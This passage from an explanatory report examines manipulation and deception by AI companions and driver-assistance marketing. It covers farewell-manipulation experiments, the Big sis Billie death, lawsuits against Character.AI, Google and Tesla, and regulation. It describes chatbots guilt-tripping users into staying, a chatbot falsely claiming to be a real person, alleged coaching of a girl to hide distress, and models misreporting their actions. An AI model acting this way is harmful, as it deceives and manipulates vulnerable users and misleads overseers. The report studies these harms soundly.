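All five tactics made people stay longer and send more messages. The fear-of-missing-out reply had the largest effect. Participants who received it sent an average of 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell, which is the source of the widely quoted 14-fold rise. The ratio is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a plain farewell. The fear-of-missing-out reply added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds, and the other four tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds.

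Some participants kept writing without being persuaded to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which participants had written at least one more message. About 75% of participants said again that they were leaving, 43% replied politely, 31% continued out of curiosity and 15% objected (some did more than one). One participant offered to come back after eight that evening, and another asked the character that had grabbed their arm, "Are you threatening me?"

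The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when Jessie replied, and tested statistically which feelings could account for the extra activity. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger was linked to more messages and more words after every tactic, but not to more time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint before leaving. Enjoyment did not explain any of the extra activity.

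Guilt did not either, although some replies seem designed to cause it. This may be because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may well feel guilty about leaving it, but this experiment did not test that. The conclusions about feelings are also less certain than those about behaviour, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings, which participants rated only after the conversation.

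Another weakness is that the plain farewell used for comparison, "Goodbye and take care", closes the conversation, while the manipulative replies give people something to answer. A friendly question such as "Will you be back tomorrow?" might also have prompted another message. The experiment did not test such a question, so it cannot separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of keeping the conversation open.

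A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the fear-of-missing-out reply, after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. It worked about equally well after both, so its effect does not seem to depend on long acquaintance. People who received it were more curious than those who received a plain farewell (about 68 compared with 51 on a 100-point scale), but they did not expect more enjoyment from continuing the conversation.

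In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye to an imaginary app and the app's reply, then rated their intention to stop using the app if they were the user. On a 100-point scale, the ratings averaged 74 after the restraint reply, 70 after the emotional neglect reply, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Companies therefore have a reason to choose the fear-of-missing-out tactic, since it kept people longest and carried the least risk of losing them.

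According to a 2026 summary of the same research, curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intention to manipulate them. But De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when an app uses fear of missing out. When the researchers asked, people did rate a reply that used this tactic as more manipulative than a neutral one, so they may recognise it when they stop to judge it but miss it during a conversation.

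### The man who set out to meet Big sis Billie

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, left home with a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually a chatbot called Big sis Billie, a persona Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. He fell on his way to the train, injuring his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, drawing on the chat transcript and interviews with Wongbandue's family.

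Wongbandue, who had a stroke in 2017 and had recently begun to have bouts of confusion, told the chatbot about both. According to Reuters, he never said he wanted romantic role play, but the chatbot flirted with him and proposed meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was, and later gave him a street address and a door code.

A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type below the persona's name. A blue check mark, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture. A careful reader could have worked out that Billie was an AI, but when Wongbandue asked the chatbot directly, its answer contradicted the label.

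This was deception in the broad sense, and the transcript documents it unusually well. Calling it deception in the narrow sense is harder, because nobody has shown that anyone at Meta wanted users to believe Billie was human. But Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Meta could have foreseen that a flirtatious chatbot without such restrictions would mislead someone.

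The chatbot's part in the death is less certain than its part in the false belief. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, classed the case as an AI incident in its incident monitor, on the grounds that the chatbot's behaviour "directly led" to the injury and death (OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025)). That reasoning leaves out several steps. The chatbot's invitation explains why he was hurrying to a station after dark, but the death certificate records only neck injuries, and his poor health may have contributed. His wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of going, and police officers told the family that they could not stop him. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real, which is plausible given how often he asked whether it was.

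Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots may tell users they are real. It said only that Big sis Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be". Jenner, a model, had lent her likeness to an earlier version. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that had allowed romantic conversations with children, calling them erroneous, but kept those allowing romantic role play with adults. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates. The family shared the transcript to warn others and is not publicly known to have sued.

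In a separate case, New Mexico's attorney general is suing Meta over harm to children. Court filings cite internal messages in which safety staff objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024. One employee wrote that the team had pushed for parental controls but that managers had refused, saying it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision. Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively to give an inaccurate picture, according to 444's *Zuckerberg jóváhagyta, hogy kiskorúak is beszélhessenek szexbotokkal* (2026), a Hungarian account of Reuters' reporting. The messages are evidence that staff recognised risks to children, but they do not concern confused adults who mistake a chatbot for a person.

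### The death of a teenager and the Character.AI settlement

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, where he had talked to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually manipulative relationship and that its messages had encouraged his suicide. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports her account that the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to return to it shortly before he died.

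Garcia's lawsuit also alleged deception. According to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she said the product was designed mainly for sexual role play but presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. Her lawyers argued that the company had few if any ways to protect her son or alert an adult.

A Character.AI spokesperson told Reuters that the company prominently informs users that its characters are not real people and has safeguards on their conversations with children. The notice would rebut a claim that the boy mistook the chatbot for a human, but not the claim of manipulation, because a teenager can know that a character is fictional and still feel unable to leave it.

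A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds but did not decide whether the allegations were true. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher), and Google, which had hired the founders in 2024. The defendants also settled four other cases.

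The court filings did not disclose the settlement terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death. He had also been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

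Families have since brought similar claims over general-purpose assistants. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over Gemini, alleging that it had helped her plan a suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She did not attempt suicide. The claim relies partly on California's new law on companion chatbots, although her lawyers say she came across Gemini in a Google search without seeking it out. According to Wilkins in *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, Google responded that it had long shown crisis-line information in search and had built the same protection into its AI search features. No court has yet tested the allegations.

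### Why the experiments and the deaths answer different questions

In the farewell experiments, the researchers assigned replies at random, so they can conclude that the replies caused people to stay longer. But the participants were adults who talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes and said goodbye because they were instructed to. The researchers did not look for lasting harm, and chatting for another 80 seconds is not in itself an injury. In this report's terms, the experiments show a demonstrated effect.

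In a report of a death, by contrast, the harm is certain and severe, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. The evidence of a cause is stronger in Wongbandue's case than in most, because the transcript contains an invitation that he acted on. The public record of the Florida case is weaker evidence, since it consists largely of one side's claims.

Collecting more case reports would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that an app has five million users and that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the app did not exist. That would be 500 deaths a year. If the app increased the risk by a tenth, there would be 550, and no one could tell from the individual histories which 50 it had added. If it reduced the risk by a tenth, there would be 450, and no one could identify the 50 people it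 had saved.

A better study would compare large groups over months. A company could remove manipulative farewells for a random half of its adult users and measure how both halves slept, felt and spent their time, which would expose no one to a new risk. De Freitas and colleagues call for long-term research and for studies of adolescents, who may be more vulnerable than the adults in their experiments.

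### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

According to Karpas, the same researchers had earlier found that chatbots made people feel less lonely, and this led De Freitas to look at the harms as well. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* cites the team's 2025 paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, as evidence that people gain social benefits from these apps.

People could feel less lonely with a companion app and still see their friends less, and the relief might fade as the novelty wears off. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas has also found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. The effects of these relationships may take years to appear.

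A companion app can comfort someone during a conversation and then manipulate them when they try to leave, so the finding is compatible with the farewell study. The comfort may make the manipulation more effective, because a lonely user has more to lose by ending the conversation, but the experiments did not test this. De Freitas told Karpas that chatbots could in theory provide the benefits without the harms. None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative, which suggests that at least the farewells can be harmless.

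Wongbandue's widow, Linda, made a similar distinction when she spoke to Horwitz. She said many people her age suffer from depression, and she could accept an AI that helped someone out of a slump. But she asked what right companies had to add romance.

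## Rulings by courts and regulators

Many of the lawsuits over Autopilot crashes ended in settlements, as did the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. Most existing rulings address narrower questions than whether a product deceived its users.

A regulator enforcing an advertising law asks whether a statement is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and does not need to find a customer who believed it. In a product liability case, a jury decides whether a design was unreasonably dangerous and helped cause an injury, which can be true even if the company never said anything false. A claim for negligent misrepresentation is closest to the everyday idea of being deceived, because the claimant must show that they relied on a careless false statement and lost something as a result.

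Standards of proof also differ, and a settlement requires no proof. In most civil cases, claimants only have to show that their account is more likely true than not. Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a jury can award punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating a victim.

### California's case against Tesla's names

From May 2021, Tesla described its driver-assistance features on its website as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed formal accusations against Tesla in November 2023. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla made these claims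 and still cannot.

Tesla initially argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). This defence had little to do with what the names meant.

Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in Oakland in July 2025, according to Automotive Report's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*. She objected to the two names for different reasons. In her view, "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. Aircraft autopilots need a pilot to supervise them, so Tesla could defend the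 word as accurate, but a buyer who knows nothing about flying may think an autopilot replaces the pilot.

Cox called the term "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". According to Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*, she found that reasonable consumers could infer from it that the car can operate safely without human oversight, and that this belief is wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

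She used the word "intentionally", so her description would count as deception even under a definition that requires intent. But in its summary of the decision, the DMV says only that the names were misleading, which was enough to break state law.

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. (Some newspapers reported 90 days.)

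Tesla replied on X that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Even if that is true of the DMV's case, the charge does not require a customer complaint. Drivers who wrongly believe their car will brake for a crossing lorry also have no reason to complain until it fails to. Some buyers had complained in a separate federal lawsuit that began in 2022.

Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" after the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed its accusations. In January 2026, it stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

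Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) reports the company's claim that everyone who bought or used the features had first seen "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous.

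Those statements may not have been enough. The AutonoDrive experiment showed that drivers can know they must supervise a car and still expect too much of it.

Electrek reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert witness also found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names Tesla uses. Electrek is very critical of Tesla and does not give the poll's questions, so the figure needs some caution.

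### Buyers who wanted to sue together

The federal lawsuit concerns Tesla's claim that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of California buyers to sue as a group. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025) quotes her reasoning that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read Tesla's description of it. Because this reasoning depended on the claim being on Tesla's website, Lin limited the group to people who bought while it was there.

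On 16 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out her order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether Tesla's claim was false, and the case continues. For now, the buyers cannot sue jointly, and few people would pay for their own lawsuit to recover the price of a software package.

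This is consistent with the DMV's decision, because an advertisement can be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer even when nobody can prove which of several thousand people read it.

More buyers made similar allegations in June 2026, when *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleged that Tesla misrepresented the hardware and charged up to $15,000 for the feature. Two weeks before the DMV's decision, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of an investor suit accusing Tesla and Musk of deceiving shareholders about the technology. Perera (2025), in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, reports that the investors had failed to identify a false statement on which they could sue.

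### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car went through flashing lights and a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who had stopped there with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. He suffered broken bones and a brain injury.

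"I trusted the technology too much," McGee testified, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). He had believed that if the car detected something ahead, it would warn him and brake. This is unusually direct evidence of over-trust, since investigators of the Williston crash had to guess at a dead driver's beliefs. But McGee had a strong reason to put some of the blame on Tesla. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee had also admitted he knew he could not use Autopilot hands-free, according to the Miami Herald (2025). The AutonoDrive experiment suggests that a driver can know such a limit and still trust the system too much.

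McGee had ignored many warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that his car had locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned it. One of these "strikeouts" happened on the drive that ended in the crash. Each time, he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive.

#### What the jury had to decide

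Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025). The verdict therefore does not establish that Tesla's advertising misled McGee, although some commentators have treated it as if it did. Bloom let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. The failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

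Florida has two tests for a defective design. One compares the design's risks with its usefulness. Under the other, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. This second test covers foreseeable misuse. It can also make a product's name legally relevant even without a misrepresentation claim, because a name like "Autopilot" may lead consumers to expect more safety from the same car.

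The plaintiffs criticised three features of the car's design. Drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, including the one where McGee crashed. The car checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel, a method NHTSA also criticised in its Autopilot defect investigation. The emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane.

Tesla (2025) answered in its post-trial motion that no car could have prevented this crash in 2019. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he had not read the warnings. Tesla's lawyer also pointed out that he had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and argued that the dropped phone was the only cause.

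The accelerator argument is a good answer to the complaint about emergency braking, but it is less convincing against the claim that Tesla should have used a design that kept Autopilot off that road or locked McGee out for longer after a strikeout. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation. People also drop phones in ordinary cars, but a driver who knows that nothing else is steering may be less willing to search the floor. Bloom left the question to the jury.

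#### Fault and damages

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The result depended heavily on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. If McGee had been injured and sued, Tesla could have owed nothing under the same division of blame.

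Tesla and the plaintiffs also dispute the size of the punitive award. Tesla says the limit is three times its own share of the compensation, or about $129 million, which would reduce its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all the compensation, or $387 million, so the $200 million award could stand. Tesla has also asked for much larger cuts. If a court reduced its share of the compensation to $23 million and capped punitive damages at the same amount, Tesla would owe $46 million.

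Tesla mainly argues that it should owe no punitive damages. It says that Florida requires "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" and that a state appeals court rejected such damages in a very similar Autopilot case. It also says that irrelevant evidence inflamed the jury, including evidence about crash data that Tesla had denied having until the plaintiffs' expert recovered it. The company calls the denial an honest mistake and notes that Bloom found no bad faith. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much of the $200 million punished Autopilot's design and how much reflected anger about the data.

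Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support the appeal because they fear the verdict could stifle innovation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which recounts Electrek's reporting in Chinese.

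In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee about its safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's latest request to throw out the verdict.

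### The staged video of 2016

Bloom's pre-trial opinion also discussed a video that Tesla released in 2016. In the video, a caption says that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car is driving itself. A Tesla then drives through streets and parks.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in another crash case in 2022 about how the company made the video. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. He said the team had mapped the route in advance, drivers had taken over during test runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. He also said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system rather than what customers could already buy.

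The caption included none of this. Even if the car did all the driving in the final footage, showing only a successful run after several failures gives a false idea of how reliable it was. The same is true of a robot demonstration that depends on a hidden operator. No ruling has established how many buyers saw the video or changed their driving because of it.

### Names in other countries

In July 2020, a regional court in Munich ruled against Tesla's use of "Autopilot included" and "full potential for autonomous driving" in German advertising. An association that polices unfair competition had brought the case. The court thought the phrases would lead an average buyer to believe that the car could drive itself and that German law allowed it to. Cox drew the same distinction between technology and law in a ruling five years later.

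In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" to advertise driver assistance systems. The month before, three people had died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. Tesla had already removed "FSD" from its system's Chinese name when the ministry acted. Such a rule spares regulators from having to prove in a lawsuit that a particular name confuses people, but it may also ban names that confuse nobody.

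South Korea's competition regulator fined Tesla 2.85 billion won in January 2023 for exaggerating how far its cars can travel in cold weather, rather than for the names of its driver-assistance features. A false range claim is easier to prove than a misleading name because testers can measure range.

In Europe, Tesla dropped "Self-Driving" from its branding in October 2026 to satisfy regulators, according to Claims Journal.

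Changing a name probably most affects people who have not yet driven the car. After a few weeks, an owner's beliefs may depend more on how the car behaves than on its name, which would fit the answers of Super Cruise owners in the 2022 IIHS survey.

### Recordings, refunds and a fine for Replika

American regulators have acted against voice assistants mainly over privacy. In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. Amazon had assured parents that they could delete recordings, but according to the complaint, it sometimes kept the transcripts after they did so. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case. The settlement also barred Amazon from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

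The alleged deception concerned Amazon's promise about a delete button, not Alexa's friendly voice. Regulators could compare that promise with what Amazon stored. A claim that a warm voice makes people trust an assistant too much would be much harder to prove.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is one of the few cases in which a tribunal found that a particular person had relied on a chatbot's false answer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

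British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, the kind of claim that Bloom had not let the Benavides jury consider. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer, which he had saved in a screenshot. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also said the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

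Moffatt over-trusted the chatbot in the sense that he relied on it for an answer it could not give correctly. The tribunal nevertheless considered his reliance reasonable and held the airline responsible. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning would also fit the case of an owner who believes a robot's or app's statements about itself.

The main European penalty against a companion app concerned data, as the Alexa case did. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had processed users' data without a proper legal basis, had not adequately informed them about this, and had no effective way of checking their ages, although Luka said it excluded minors. The decision did not rule on whether an app that says it loves its users is manipulating them.

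In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, so the orders do not establish that any of the companies did something wrong.

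### Disclosure laws and users who already know

Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. It also requires companies to give users they know to be children a reminder every three hours to take a break. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

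Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, and that most focus on disclosure rather than manipulative design. The researcher Luria says that nearly all users already know they are talking to software, and thinks the focus on disclosure misunderstands how people use chatbots.

A company could argue in its defence that users who know they are talking to a chatbot hold no false belief about it. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of deception about whether the chatbot is human, but not to a charge of manipulation, which doesn't require a false belief. Owners of the Tamagotchi, a 1990s electronic pet that died if neglected, knew it was a toy and became attached to it anyway. Turkle argues that people feel they are in a relationship with such a machine even when they know it understands nothing.

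Disclosure also comes at the wrong time to prevent manipulative farewells. In the farewell experiments, people talked to the companion for at most 15 minutes before saying goodbye, so they would never have seen a three-hour reminder. A notice at the start would not have explained why the app urged them to stay.

The phrase "nearly all users" leaves out people like Thongbue Wongbandue, who asked the chatbot Big sis Billie whether it was real despite the notice in the chat. A rule requiring the chatbot to answer that question truthfully would have helped him more than another label.

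### Europe's ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

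Distorting behaviour can be the aim of the technique or only its effect. This partly avoids the difficulty of proving intent when a company keeps whichever farewell message works best. Lawyers could still argue about whether the company's technique was "purposefully" manipulative.

De Freitas told Karpas that regulators may want to define which influences are acceptable when users cannot perceive them. The fear-of-missing-out farewell is a good test of whether Europe's ban does this. De Freitas says the farewell is hard to notice, but it delayed people by only about 80 seconds. To apply the ban, a regulator would probably have to show that such delays add up to significant harm, such as lost sleep over many months. The farewell experiments did not measure such harm.

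## Recorded harms compared with predicted ones

Europe's ban covers likely harm as well as harm that has already happened, so regulators will have to judge predictions. Researchers have been predicting harms from social robots for well over a decade, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, Scheutz (2011) warned about people becoming attached to robots that cannot return the feeling. Sharkey and Sharkey cite his concern that a company could exploit such a bond to sell its products. They add several predictions of their own, and call the dangers to babies and to children's friendships speculative.

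| Prediction | Evidence up to November 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will exploit attachment to sell products | Emotional farewells kept people chatting in experiments, but there is no confirmed case of a sale made this way | Demonstrated effect on time spent; sales still predicted |
| Children will confide in toys without knowing who may see or use what they say | Strangers saw children's conversations with Bondu toys | Recorded harm to privacy; use for selling still predicted |
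| Vulnerable adults will worry about their robots | A robot cat's meowing distressed some people with dementia | Demonstrated effect |
| People will give robots responsibilities beyond their abilities | Drivers did this with cars, and some died; there is no similar record for robot carers or teachers | Recorded harm for cars; still predicted for robots |
| Relatives and carers will spend less time with old people who have robots | No good measurements | Still predicted |
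| Children will miss out on friendships with other children | No good long-term evidence | Still predicted |
| Babies left with robots for long periods will not form secure attachments | Only indirect evidence | Still predicted |

### Selling to people who are attached

The farewell experiments come closest to the harm Scheutz feared, but they did not test long-term attachments, and they measured time spent and messages sent rather than purchases.

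In an abstract with the same title as his chapter, Scheutz imagined a hacker who takes over a personal robot and makes it recommend products to its trusting owner. He pointed out that empathy or guilt might stop a human friend from doing this, but that the robot would probably not feel bad. Hackers have since taken over home robots, but the hijackers of the Ecovacs vacuums used them to shout abuse and chase a dog.

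The abstract also said that social robots could "possibly completely destroy human societies". No recorded harm comes close to that scale. Scheutz later co-wrote a more moderate assessment, *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which recommends rethinking relationships with social robots to keep the benefits of attachment while avoiding as much of the harm as possible.

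A company could profit from an owner's attachment to a robot by charging a subscription, without saying anything false. Lit Hub's *on what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* describes a version of Sony's robot dog Aibo that cost $2,899.99 and relied on Sony's servers for some of its memory and computation. The required subscription was free for three years, and Sony had not announced the price after that. Charging for servers is reasonable, but someone who has lived with the dog for three years would find it hard to refuse a high price. If Sony made the dog whimper whenever a subscription was about to lapse, that would be evidence of exploitation, but nobody has reported anything like that.

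### Secrets told to toys

The prediction about children's confidences has held up best. Two researchers could open children's conversations with Bondu toys and see the children's names, birth dates and family details, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them* adds that the information included favourite snacks and the goals parents had set for their children's development. Strangers saw what children had told a toy in private, which harms the children's privacy even if the strangers meant well.

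In a larger case in October 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who had earlier found the flaw in DJI's vacuums, could access 13 million conversations with Eiliko, a small talking robot. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) says the exposure appeared to include every active Eiliko, an average of about 190 conversations per robot. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) reports that thousands of children's profiles were also exposed. Adults talk to the robot too, so it is unclear how many of the conversations were with children.

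Besides leaks, Sharkey and Sharkey feared that a company might use what a child confides to influence what the child buys. The exposed records show that toy companies hold the information they would need to do this, but not that they have used it this way. Such toys also share some data in normal use, because they often rely on another company's language model, such as Gemini, to produce their answers.

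### Predictions that nobody has properly tested

Sharkey and Sharkey base their warning about babies on indirect evidence from reports about children who had little human contact in Romanian orphanages, and from Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys lived alone with artificial mothers made of wire or cloth. This evidence shows how badly an infant needs a living carer, but not what happens to a baby who has a robot as well as attentive parents, which is how most families would presumably use one.

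Sharkey and Sharkey cite a study by Tanaka and colleagues (2007) in which toddlers bonded with a social robot over five months at a day-care centre. This is some direct evidence that very young children form bonds with robots, but not that the bonds harm them, and these toddlers also had human carers.

Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers gave sexualised answers to questions. It was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. This is a good reason to test the toys, but it doesn't show whether they weaken a child's attachment to its parents.

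The prediction about old people depends on what their relatives do. Families might visit less often if they decide that a robot pet is meeting an older person's need for company, or more often if it gives visiting grandchildren something to play with. Researchers could test this by giving robots to some care homes, chosen at random, and counting visits at homes with and without them. In 2024, the ethics committee of France's national research organisation was still recommending large, long-term studies of how social robots affect relationships between people (CNRS Ethics Committee, 2024).

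Sharkey and Sharkey warned about leaving babies in a robot's care for long periods, but hardly any parents do this, so the lack of evidence does not refute these predictions. Their paper does not discuss a harm that did occur, the effect on a child when the company behind a robot friend closes, as Moxie's maker did four years later.

### Two meanings of "AI deception"

Most of the deception on record comes from a product's design or marketing, such as a doll with a hidden microphone or a name that overstates what the product can do. AI researchers, however, often use the word to mean that a model misleads its developers or users, for example by misreporting what it has done. Both are deception in the broad sense because both cause false beliefs.

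Misleading product names and false accounts from a model need different remedies. A company chooses its product's name and can change it, but a model's false accounts may be an unwanted result of training, and the company may not know about them until it runs the right test.

A company's design and a model's own statements can deceive the same person. Meta gave the chatbot Big sis Billie a human persona, and the model behind it then assured Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real. A model's false statement about itself has therefore already misled a consumer, with grave consequences, though the statement was about what the chatbot was, not what it had done.

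The word "deceptive" can wrongly suggest intent. A test can show that a model's report does not match its actions without showing that the model meant to mislead anyone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even experts describe AI in language that assumes it has understanding or agency, which is the point in dispute.

### False reports from OpenAI's models

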